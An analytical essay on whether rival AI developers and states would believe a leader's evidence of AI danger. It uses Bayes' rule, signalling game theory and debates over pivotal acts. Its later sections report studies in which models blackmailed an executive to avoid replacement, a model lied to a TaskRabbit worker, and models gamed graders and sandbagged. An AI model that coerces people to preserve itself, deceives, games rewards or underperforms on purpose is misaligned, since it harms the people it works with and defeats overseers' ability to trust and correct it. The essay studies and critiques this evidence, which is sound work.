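# Would rivals believe the leading AI developer's evidence of danger?

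## What would the leading developer be trying to prove, and to whom?

A handful of companies build the world's most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some of the people who run them, and many outside researchers, think the technology could do harm on a very large scale, either because people use it to attack computer networks or make weapons, or because the systems act against their operators' wishes. The company or state with the most capable systems (the *leader*) will probably see signs of such danger first, since it tests the strongest models before anyone else can. Stopping alone would not remove the danger, because a competing company or state (a *rival*) could carry on and later run into the same trouble. So a leader that takes its own findings seriously has to persuade its rivals to slow down too, using *danger evidence* such as test results, transcripts, incident reports and live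 demonstrations. Rivals have an obvious reason to doubt this evidence, because the leader gains if they act on it.

### Who leads, and what the leader holds

The leader is hard to name in late 2026. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines its test results for each model into one score, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's best model at 50. All three companies then released new flagships, Anthropic on 9 November, OpenAI on 17 November and Google in steps between 10 and 18 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

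By the end of that month, each of the three developers had a model at the top of at least one ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, but only at its maximum setting. At the setting below that, Fable and its competitors tied at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, in the week covered on 30 November by *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a rankings digest from the Chinese news site IT之家.

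The lead among companies can change within a month, so a firm that dismisses a rival's warning in October may want to issue its own in November. The lead between states is clearer, since all three companies are American. Public rankings also don't capture everything a leader knows. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 alongside Fable 5.2. TecAdmin describes Mythos as the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it largely to organisations that pass its checks. A rival can buy access to Fable but may never see what Mythos does.

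A trained model consists of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. All of the November flagships are closed-weight, so customers can send requests to the developer's servers but cannot download the model. Developers of *open-weight* models, such as DeepSeek in China, publish the weights for anyone to use. A competitor can still copy some of a closed model's ability through *distillation*, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers, and this requires only a large supply of those answers. A leader that lets a rival examine a dangerous system at length may therefore give the rival some of that system's abilities along with the proof.

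### The 2022 argument over pivotal acts

The proposal to win others over with evidence grew out of an argument about using force. By 2022 some people who worried about AI had concluded that the first group to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people), ought to use it for a *pivotal act*, a single action that ends the danger, such as disabling every competitor's hardware. In a passage that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, argues that the first builders must be able to do something with their AGI that prevents the world's destruction, because if an act within ordinary human power were enough, people could do it now.

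The AI researcher Andrew Critch rejected this argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers aligned it very carefully with human values, and that if one group builds AGI safely while other projects carry on, one of those projects will probably build unsafe AGI eventually. But he denied that the first group should therefore attack the rest. He wrote that a company with such a plan frightens its competitors long before it acts, which makes them race harder and take more risks.

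The company also does not have to do everything itself. On the way to AGI it will probably develop surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to "neutral-but-influential outsiders" who had not believed them possible and can then help to bring in regulation. Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch named this alternative the *pivotal process*, in which many companies and states each take separate steps towards the safe outcome. He expected it to require more coordination and involve less extreme risk-taking.

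The premise that Critch shared with his opponents is open to doubt. A reader of the post's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why other projects would have to end in disaster if the first AGI were safe, since the leading project could use it to deploy vaccines, deter attackers and broker agreements. Persuading rivals would still help a leader that could protect everyone this way, but a leader that could not would have to rely almost entirely on persuasion.

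Most of the criticism, however, was that demonstrations would not work. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, drew a comparison with virology. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) explains that gain-of-function research alters the genomes of pathogens to add abilities, so that scientists can study how the pathogens work and develop vaccines. This research has produced at least one very frightening demonstration. Schmidt (2021), in *Gain-of-function research*, recounts how two laboratories independently altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air among ferrets, which virologists use to model disease in mammals. He gives the virus's death rate among infected people as 60 percent. The US National Institutes of Health called a meeting about the results in 2012. Wentworth pointed out that ten years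 later the world had still not banned such research, even though there were scary demonstrations and ideas for regulation. He asked why governments would then join to stop dangerous AI, which is harder to recognise as a danger and has a giant economic incentive behind it.

Yudkowsky made the same comparison more bluntly. Replying to Critch's suggestion, elsewhere in the post, that humanity at large should have tools for shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, he wrote, "Go get gain-of-function banned, even, that should be vastly simpler." Critch answered that, viewing the question from outside, he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but he did not think it productive to give up on mainstream institutions.

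The comparison has held up only in part. Wentworth later wrote that he should lose some credit for it because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI work, though he still didn't expect a ban. In virology, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and resumed it in 2017. Early in Donald Trump's second term, The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reported that he was preparing a crackdown. According to the article, scientists had kept the debate among themselves for years, until Covid. The pandemic, and the suspicion that it began in a laboratory, seem to have moved politicians more than the ferret experiments did. Washington has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, a costlier step than anything it has done about virus research. That is a strong reaction to AI's power, but its aim is to deny the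 technology to a competitor, which is quite different from what Critch had in mind.

Critch's proposal relies on "neutral" outsiders, and a leading developer's rivals are not neutral. Outsiders lose little by believing the demonstration, but a rival that believes it may lose its place in the race. Critch's post also condemns demonstrating powerful threats and bargaining with competitors to shut down "or else", which it lists with hacking and sabotage as forcible methods. A competitor can see an ultimatum in a demonstration that a regulator would treat as evidence.

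### What the leader claims, and what it asks for

Danger evidence can support quite different claims, and the differences matter for anyone who wants to check them.

A *capability claim* is a claim that a system can do something harmful. Anthropic made one in November 2026, when it said that Mythos 5.2, a successor to Claude Mythos Preview, found 10.2 percent more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on an internal test of rediscovering known flaws. A rival with access to both models and the test could rerun it and check the result.

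A *behaviour claim* is a claim that a system does harmful things its developer did not intend. The year's most prominent example is OpenAI's report in August 2026 that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Behaviour depends on circumstances, so a second party's failure to reproduce it does not refute the claim. Behaviour claims also depend heavily on interpretation. Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned" because it pursues what an automated grader will reward at the expense of what the user meant, and sometimes appears to hold back effort. Another user might read the same transcripts and conclude that the product is clumsy.

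A *forecast claim* is a claim that future systems will become dangerous or uncontrollable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on one in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems were starting to improve their successors, and the case for slowing down depends on where that leads. Tests of present systems can make a forecast more or less plausible, but they can't settle it.

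The leader can most easily prove that its model has dangerous capabilities, but that claim gives a rival the least reason to stop. Wentworth noted that everybody knows what a plague looks like, whereas the central problems in AI are hard to notice. A rival who learns that a model can break into networks also learns that such a model is worth having. One commenter on Critch's post expected AI's usefulness to create far more pressure to build it than its remote-sounding risk would create to regulate it. Another warned that demonstrations of capability might spark arms races.

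The developer's claim of danger comes with a request to slow down, accept limits on training, and admit inspectors. A rival can accept the claim and reject the request without contradicting itself. Critch responded this way to the pivotal-act argument in 2022, accepting both premises but rejecting the conclusion. A rival government might agree that a system is dangerous but still hold that the leader should stop first because it built the system, that a halt today would lock in the leader's advantage, or that its own engineers can manage the risk.

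One commenter under Critch's post proposed a contract to address the problem. Before anyone had AGI, every developer would promise to stop its own attempts if the first to succeed asked it to, and the winner would promise to treat the others well. The winner would then owe the others something in return for its request, which isn't true of most warnings. The signatories would still have to judge whether the winner had really succeeded, and whether it would keep its promise once it no longer needed their cooperation.

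### Who has to believe it

Another Effective Altruism Forum reader told Critch that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. "Convince the rival" is not a plan either, because a rival is several audiences that want different things.

A rival company's engineers can often judge a test result faster than anyone else because they run similar tests on similar models. But its directors face the same problem as the leading developer. If they believe the warning and slow down alone, they lose customers to companies that don't, so convincing them may not be enough to change anything.

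A rival government can compel its own companies and use its intelligence services to check on the leader. It is also likely to think about its own survival before the public's. A commenter under Critch's post used this to explain why virus research had alarmed so few governments: a laboratory-made pathogen threatens individual people much more than it threatens a state, while a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government threatens the state itself. If he is right, certain capability claims will alarm officials more than the ferret experiments did, but a natural response would be to build the same thing faster.

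The rival's own scientists may be the audience that matters most, because officials who would never take a foreign competitor's word may take theirs. These scientists can read the evidence, some may already share the worry, and some advise the government. There is reason for caution about them, though, because their careers depend on the field whose dangers they are assessing, as is also true of experts in gain-of-function research. To reach a rival government through its scientists, the leading developer has to give them evidence they can examine themselves and defend to sceptical officials.

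### Three hostile readings

A suspicious rival has three ways to explain a warning away, and nothing stops it from using them together.

The rival can call the warning *propaganda*, meaning that the leader publishes it to shape opinion, whether to look responsible, to make its products seem powerful, or to justify measures against the rival. On this reading, the evidence may be accurate but selected and inflated. The suspicion is easy to understand when developers use much the same language to sell their products as to warn about them. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown offered a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" for $20 a month.

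Or the rival can treat the warning as a stalling tactic, meant to make everyone else pause while the leader carries on or rebuilds a lead that has shrunk. When one point separates the top two models, as it did in October, even a short delay by a rival helps the leader, so the leader has this motive whether or not the danger is real. A rival can hold this view and still believe all the evidence.

A rival who alleges *fabrication* believes the leader edited the transcripts, staged the demonstration, or trained the model to misbehave and then expressed alarm when it did. Claims about a model's behaviour are the most open to this charge, because the developer controls both the model and the conditions under which it misbehaved. Proof that a transcript is authentic would help answer the charge of editing, but it would not help persuade a rival who suspects the warning is a stalling tactic and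 wants to know whether the leader has stopped too.

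## Why would a rational rival discount a true warning?

A rival that weighs evidence correctly can hear a true warning and hardly change its mind. It does not know whether the warning is true, and the leader might have issued it even if it were false, to get publicity or extend its lead. The more likely the rival thinks that is, the less the warning should change its mind.

### What a warning is worth

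Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, can be used to calculate how much a warning should change a rival's belief. Suppose the rival initially gives the danger a probability of 20 percent, and expects the leader to warn 90 percent of the time if the danger is real. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 200, and the leader warns in 180 of those. If the leader also warns in 10 percent of the 800 cases without danger, it issues 80 false warnings. So 180 of the 260 warnings are true, and a rival that hears one should raise its belief to 69 percent. If the leader instead warns in 80 percent of the cases without danger, it issues 640 false warnings alongside the same 180 true ones, and a warning should raise the rival's belief only from 20 percent to 22 percent.

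The false-alarm rate can be that high even if nobody lies. A leader that misreads its tests, or is more easily alarmed than its rival, will also often warn when there is no danger.

A rational rival multiplies its odds that a claim is true by the evidence's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 9 for the first leader's warning (90 divided by 10) and only 1.125 for the second's. Odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 percent probability, therefore become 2.25 to 1 after the first warning and barely change after the second.

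Suppose the rival still puts the chance of danger at 22 percent and can run a check that supports the warning 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the rival's estimate to 82 percent. But if the check relies on the leader's own materials, such as its test files or a demonstration on its machines, the rival may think it would come out positive half the time even without danger, because the leader could have arranged the result. The ratio then falls to 1.6, and a positive result raises the estimate to only 31 percent.

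The strong check is risky for the leader because a negative result would lower the rival's confidence in the warning to about 6 percent. A leader that knew its warning was false would expect a negative result 19 times in 20, so offering a strong check is some evidence of sincerity.

Multiplying ratios in this way is only valid if the pieces of evidence could be wrong independently. Ten transcripts from one laboratory's test shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence, because if the laboratory set up the test badly or staged it, all ten are worthless.

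Whether 31 percent is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose the rival loses a fixed amount by pausing and four times as much by continuing when the danger is real. It should then pause once it thinks the probability of danger is above 25 percent, so the weak check would be enough to change its decision even though it still thinks the warning is probably false. If it would lose only twice as much by continuing, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A leader that expects catastrophe and a rival that expects a manageable accident can therefore agree on the probability of danger but disagree about whether to pause.

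A rival has little evidence for estimating the leader's false-alarm rate. A weather forecaster's record runs to thousands of forecasts, but leading AI developers have issued few serious warnings, and it isn't yet clear which of the larger ones were false. The rival therefore has to guess the rate from the leader's motives, and can easily pick a rate that suits it.

### When talk costs nothing

Economists use the motives of the sender and receiver to work out how much a warning can convey. *Cheap talk* is a message that its sender loses nothing by sending and its receiver cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies how much a well-informed sender can convey through such messages to a receiver with somewhat different interests.

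In the simplest version of their model, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The leader knows the number and the rival doesn't. The leader sends a message, and the rival then chooses a level of caution, from 0 (carry on as before) to 1 (stop completely). The rival wants its caution to equal the danger. The leader wants the rival's caution to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, *b*, which represents the leader's gain from a slower competitor. Each side loses the square of the difference between the caution it wants and the caution the rival chooses.

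The leader's reports cannot stay both precise and honest. Suppose *b* = 0.1 and the rival believes whatever number it hears. A leader that sees a danger of 0.5 wants caution of 0.6, so it reports 0.6. A rival that understands this subtracts 0.1 from every report, and the leader then has a reason to report 0.7. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side has a reason to change on its own) the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

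With two intervals, the leader has two usable words, "low" and "high", and some boundary *x* between them. A rival that hears "low" knows that the danger lies between 0 and *x* and does best to choose the midpoint, *x*/2. If it hears "high" it chooses (1 + *x*)/2. For the boundary to hold, a leader that sees a danger of exactly *x* must not care which word it uses, so the caution it wants, *x* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the rival's two responses:

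*x* + *b* = (2*x* + 1)/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

The boundary is above zero only if *b* is below 1/4. Otherwise, the two sides' interests are too far apart, and the rival does best to ignore the leader. With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the rival responds to "low" with caution of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A leader at the boundary wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. A third word would work only if *b* were below 1/12, so the leader can convey only "low" or "high".

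The rival discounts the most serious warnings most. If the leader sees a danger of 0.35, it says "high", and the rival overreacts with caution of 0.65. If the leader sees a danger of 0.95, it can still only say "high", and the rival responds with the same 0.65. Stronger adjectives wouldn't help, because a leader that sees 0.35 could use them too.

The leader itself loses by this. Its average loss would be 0.01 if it could bind itself to tell the exact truth, but is about 0.04 with two words and about 0.09 if the rival ignores it. So a leader that exaggerates to try to get a little extra caution would do better on average, across all the dangers it might see, if it could not exaggerate. The rival may ignore the leader even when *b* is small, because doing so is always an equilibrium too. If the rival never listens, the leader has no reason to choose its words with care, so the rival is right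 not to listen.

Economists have found ways to convey more information. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) showed that for almost every size of bias, both sides can do better if messages sometimes go astray. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. Because an alarm may have been lost, the rival is a little more cautious after a mild message or none, so the leader has less need to raise the alarm in middling cases. Blume and colleagues point out that an impartial mediator could have the same effect by receiving a message and passing something on according to agreed odds.

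A rival that runs its own tests of the danger may get a vaguer account from the leader, even though those tests could help it catch exaggeration. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave the receiver some independent information and found that the sender's messages may become less informative as a result.

The model fits an AI leader badly. It assumes that the leader knows how great the danger is, which is roughly true for tests of what a system can do now but far from true for forecasts. It also assumes that the rival knows the size and direction of the leader's bias. But an AI company has reasons both to exaggerate danger, because it gains if competitors slow down, and to play it down, because it doesn't want to frighten customers and regulators. Blume and colleagues describe a version by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the receiver is unsure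 of the sender's bias. In that version, a sender whose interests match the receiver's can reveal the true value exactly only when it is low enough. An unbiased AI leader could therefore tell its rivals exactly how great the danger is when it is low, but not when it is high.

The model also assumes that talking does the speaker no harm, which is doubtful, at least between governments. The political scientist Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that threats can carry information even when making them does no direct harm, because a state knows that a threat will dangerously change how others see its intentions, and so makes one only when it is resolved enough. Warnings carry a similar risk. A government that announces that one of its companies has built something able to cripple networks gives its adversaries a reason to build their own faster, or to steal it. If it issues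 the warning anyway, it probably has a serious reason, though not necessarily the one it gives.

### When the rival can check

Cheap talk is the pessimistic part of the theory. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with work on *verifiable disclosure*, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. In that work, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it, as when a seller chooses whether to hand over a genuine inspection report.

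The leader does much better when it can prove the danger. Suppose the danger still lies between 0 and 1, and the leader wants as much caution from the rival as it can get. It can prove the level of danger or show nothing. If the rival responded to a lack of evidence with average caution, 0.5, every leader with proof of a danger above 0.5 would show it. The leaders that still showed nothing would then all be below 0.5, so the rival would respond to them with 0.25. Every leader above 0.25 would then have a reason to show its proof, and this would continue until only a leader with a danger of 0 showed nothing. Economists call this *unravelling*. By this logic, a leader that warns loudly but refuses to produce its evidence is admitting that the evidence is weak.

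The argument fails if the leader loses anything by showing proof. Suppose it loses 0.2, measured in the same units as caution. A leader then shows its evidence only if doing so raises the rival's caution by more than 0.2, and the unravelling stops at a danger of 0.4. Leaders below that level stay silent, and the rival responds to silence with caution of 0.2. If the loss reaches 0.5, no leader shows anything, however great the danger. This is a particular problem for capability claims, because proof that a model can break into networks may include a working attack, and a long examination gives the rival a chance to distil the model. A leader may be least willing to show its worst findings, so the rival can no longer treat a refusal as an admission that the danger is low.

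Unravelling also fails when the rival doesn't know whether the evidence exists, as Ronald Dye, who studied what companies tell their investors, pointed out in the 1980s. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the leader has run a conclusive test. Silence may then mean only that there was no test. In this example, a leader with proof of a danger below about 0.41 hides the proof, because revealing it would make the rival less cautious than silence does. The rival responds to silence as if the danger were about 0.41. If the rival is 90 percent sure that the leader has run the test, the threshold falls to 0.24.

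In Dye's case, the leader hides its reassuring results. A rival that sees six alarming transcripts, all genuine, doesn't know whether they came from ten runs or ten thousand. The leader could remove much of this doubt by announcing its tests before running them, which would burden it far less than opening up the model.

Disclosure theory also assumes that nobody can forge evidence, but a rival that suspects fabrication will not accept that assumption. Kartik's model covers the middle case, in which the sender can lie but faces a penalty for it. Blume and colleagues summarise a related model, by Kartik and others, in which senders exaggerate but the receiver can correct for it and learn the whole truth, if there is no upper limit to what the sender might report. Danger evidence probably belongs in this middle case, because faking it is possible but takes effort and risks an embarrassing leak.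 The theory does not cover forecasts, since no present test can settle them.

### Warnings that cost the sender something

A leader that cannot prove its claim can try to show that it believes the claim. A *costly signal* is an action that the sender would be unlikely to take if its message were false. Suppose that a slowdown by the rival is worth 10 to a leader that has really seen danger and 4 to a leader that only wants to protect its sales. An action that costs 6 is worth taking only for the first leader, so a rival that sees it can infer that the leader has seen danger. In terms of Bayes' rule, the cost lowers the false-alarm rate.

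Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal between states. A state *sinks costs* when it takes a loss immediately, whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer a loss later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that its voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's analysis, leaders don't bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

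Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. Separating these differences gives two more kinds. *Installment costs* fall in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. *Reducible costs* fall now, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. For an AI leader, delaying a finished product would be a sunk cost, and a contract with penalties for secretly resuming training would tie its hands. Paying for resident inspectors for years would be an installment cost, and a deposit that it gets back at the end of an agreed pause would be a reducible one.

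Quek then tested all four kinds of signal in experiments. High costs made every kind more credible. When costs were low, only signals with reducible costs were more credible than a free message. A small sacrifice by a leading AI company might therefore persuade nobody unless it takes the form of a deposit.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilising troops costs money but also makes a state likelier to win if war comes. Because the same action does both, its cost no longer rules out bluffing. Similarly, an AI company that holds back a product while its researchers keep working loses sales, but it may come out of the delay further ahead. A rival can therefore reasonably question whether the delay is evidence of danger.

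### A promise from a state about to pull ahead

A rival can believe in the danger and still distrust what the leader would do next. If the rival slows down and the leader doesn't, the leader may become strong enough to dictate terms. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the extreme form of this fear, in which a state uses far more powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival. They call this *trampling* and ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not do it.

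In the model, State A is about to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way against every other state indefinitely. Only State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and State B either starts a preventive war or waits. If State B waits, State A gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Sunk costs don't work as signals in this model. Both the restrained and the aggressive kinds of State A want to avoid the war, but the aggressive kind gains more from avoiding it because it also gets the chance to dominate afterwards. Any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive state would therefore deter a restrained one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since an aggressive state would bear them, wait and then strike.

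Tied hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. Both kinds of State A then make the promise and keep it. State B learns nothing about State A's character, but it doesn't need to, because the penalty has removed the temptation. Such a penalty is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country profited from it. Other states normally punish a promise-breaker in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer care how they deal with it. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem.

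There is also a *type shift* problem, because intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious as their power grows. State B should wait only if the chance that a restrained State A turns aggressive is no greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as the war, State B can tolerate at most a 10 percent chance, even if it is certain that State A means well today.

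Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It would be hard to choose a number of chips that would matter to a much richer future America and that today's Congress would accept, and an aggressive America might take the chips back by force. They also consider AI systems built so that they could not help with trampling at all. Adversaries would then have to verify that every known system had this limit and, harder still, that there were no systems they didn't know about.

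All of this describes the worst case, in which State B is sure the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible. Real adversaries will be unsure whether it is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it. Reassurance then only has to keep them below the point where they would go to war, and several weak measures together might do that. Patell and Guest count ordinary diplomacy among these measures. They class private assurances as cheap talk, but think officials who stress the same aims over years give some evidence of what they want.

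The model is about promises, and a warning is a claim of fact, so the result only partly applies. Sunk costs fail as a signal only when the deceiver has more to gain than the honest party. Between two companies, the honest party may have more to gain. A leader that truly expects a catastrophe gains more from a general slowdown than one that wants a few months of extra sales, so a large sacrifice can distinguish them, as in the example of 10 and 4. When the prize is lasting domination, a deceiver would sacrifice almost anything. The same sacrifice could therefore reasonably persuade a rival company but not a rival state.

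Gestures of restraint can also alarm the people they are meant to calm. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but concede that announcing this could lead adversaries to expect such weapons.

### Discounting the messenger twice

So far the rival has reasoned correctly. But psychologists have also found that people think less of a proposal because an opponent made it, a tendency they call *reactive devaluation*. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested this with peace plans in three studies, reported in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. In the first, they showed Israeli Jews a real Israeli plan and varied only its stated source. Those who believed it came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who believed it came from their own government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a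 Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

Some of this discounting is sensible. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli opinion on a two-state solution, points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an enemy's support for it is information about its value. By the same reasoning, a rival gives a self-interested warning a low likelihood ratio. But people can read a peace plan for themselves, and the author's name presumably matters less once they have.

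The third study by Maoz and colleagues examined how differences in people's interpretation of a plan's terms contribute to the effect. If knowing who proposed a plan changes how people interpret its words, reading it closely won't remove the effect. A rival that distrusts the leader may correctly discount the warning because of its source, but then, for the same reason, interpret each ambiguous transcript in the way least favourable to the warning, counting one suspicion twice. The transcripts behind a claim about a model's behaviour are easily ambiguous enough for this to happen.

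The experiments fit the AI case only loosely. They asked people to judge proposals, on which preferences can differ, whereas a claim that a model can break into a network is true or false. Governments also have specialists and procedures that should correct some of an individual's bias, though those specialists may share their government's suspicions. Devaluation probably affects a test result that the rival's engineers can rerun less than it affects the accompanying request to slow down, which is much more like a peace plan.

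When the researchers attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time, Arabs saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Jewish hawks did too, even though the government was their own, but Jewish doves did not. If officials in a rival country behave like this, some of them will discount a warning about AI even when their own government repeats it.

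## Could the evidence be staged, and could a rival tell?

A rival that calls the evidence staged may mean several things. The most serious is that the leader faked the records, either by writing up a test that nobody ran or by editing the transcripts afterwards. One rerun in front of a competent witness could expose the fakery.

A leader could also run a real test on a rigged model. It could train the model to misbehave, or give it an instruction that the published transcript leaves out. A rerun wouldn't help the rival detect this, because the rigged model would misbehave again.

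A leader that fakes nothing can still give a false overall impression by publishing only its worst transcripts. The mildest suspicion a rival could have is that the leader was honest but its test results don't carry over to real use.

The milder suspicions are often harder to settle. A witness to a test can rule out fabrication in an afternoon, but nobody may know whether the result holds in ordinary use until people have used the system for a long time.

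### The blackmail study

Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", its term for AI agents that act against the organisation they work for, is the best-known evidence of danger from 2025. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the design. The researchers placed 16 models in a fictional company, where each could read and send email, and told them to promote American industrial competitiveness. Each model then found emails showing that the company was adopting a "global perspective", that it would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The prompts ruled out milder responses, for instance by telling the model that the decision makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds.

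The researchers counted a reply as blackmail only if another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged it an attempt at blackmail and a text search also found the right email address and threatening words.

All 16 models blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan 2025) reports rates of 96 percent for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Nolan calls 79 percent the lowest rate, but an Anthropic chart reproduced by VentureBeat shows rates from 65 to 96 percent. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private affairs cut the rate from 96 to 37 percent. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

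The accusation that Anthropic made up these results is weak. Anthropic published its code, and two of the 16 models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, come from Chinese companies, so a Chinese laboratory can run the test on a model it trained itself. Anthropic also can't have secretly trained DeepSeek-R1 to misbehave. The poor result for Anthropic's own flagship model is only slight evidence of honesty, because a leader that wants everyone to slow down gains from a finding that applies to every developer.

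The instructions are easier to attack. Anthropic's researchers said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, went further in a 2026 television interview. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that the study's creators had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get blackmail, that the model was following instructions rather than scheming, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside the laboratory. A foreign government that wanted to dismiss the study could quote him.

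If Sacks is right about the 200 revisions, the study's 96 percent rate describes only the final scenario, and its percentages don't reveal how that scenario was picked. If a model blackmailed in 96 percent of runs with that version and never with the other 199, its rate across all the versions would be about half a percent. The true figure is probably higher, because researchers usually build each version on one that partly worked, but a rival can't calculate it from the published rate.

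### The comparison with signing apes

The most careful criticism came from people who want the danger taken seriously. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

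A rival could accept that a leader is entirely sincere and still suspect that its staff coaxed the behaviour out of the model. Research on teaching apes sign language had a similar problem, though none of the researchers set out to deceive anyone. It began well, when a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, counted Nim's signs, and found that the trainers had been cueing the right ones without noticing. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

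Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the AI work, including reliance on anecdotes. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described the model hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lying to him to get past a test meant to block bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

Missing controls are another weakness. In a widely cited study of models that hide their abilities, the researchers had told the models to give wrong answers, so obedience could also explain the result. Summerfield and colleagues suggest rerunning alarming scenarios with harmless content. For example, if a model wavers between an order to shut down and an order to finish its task, researchers should check whether it also wavers when given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to choose.

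They also object to describing models as if they had intentions. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly isn't revealing his own wishes, and his performance doesn't predict what he will do offstage. They say the blackmail study shows that models can produce such behaviour but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting.

Some of these objections have good replies. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that researchers may need hundreds of prompts but argues that the work is still useful, because it aims to find out whether the behaviour exists and what brings it out. The post proposes using the time people take to elicit a behaviour as a guide to how likely it is, which would make the 200 revisions useful data.

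The need for controls also depends on the claim. One counterexample, however contrived, refutes a developer's claim that its model always behaves well. The actor comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, since a model's users mostly meet one character, the helpful assistant, and need to know what that character does under pressure.

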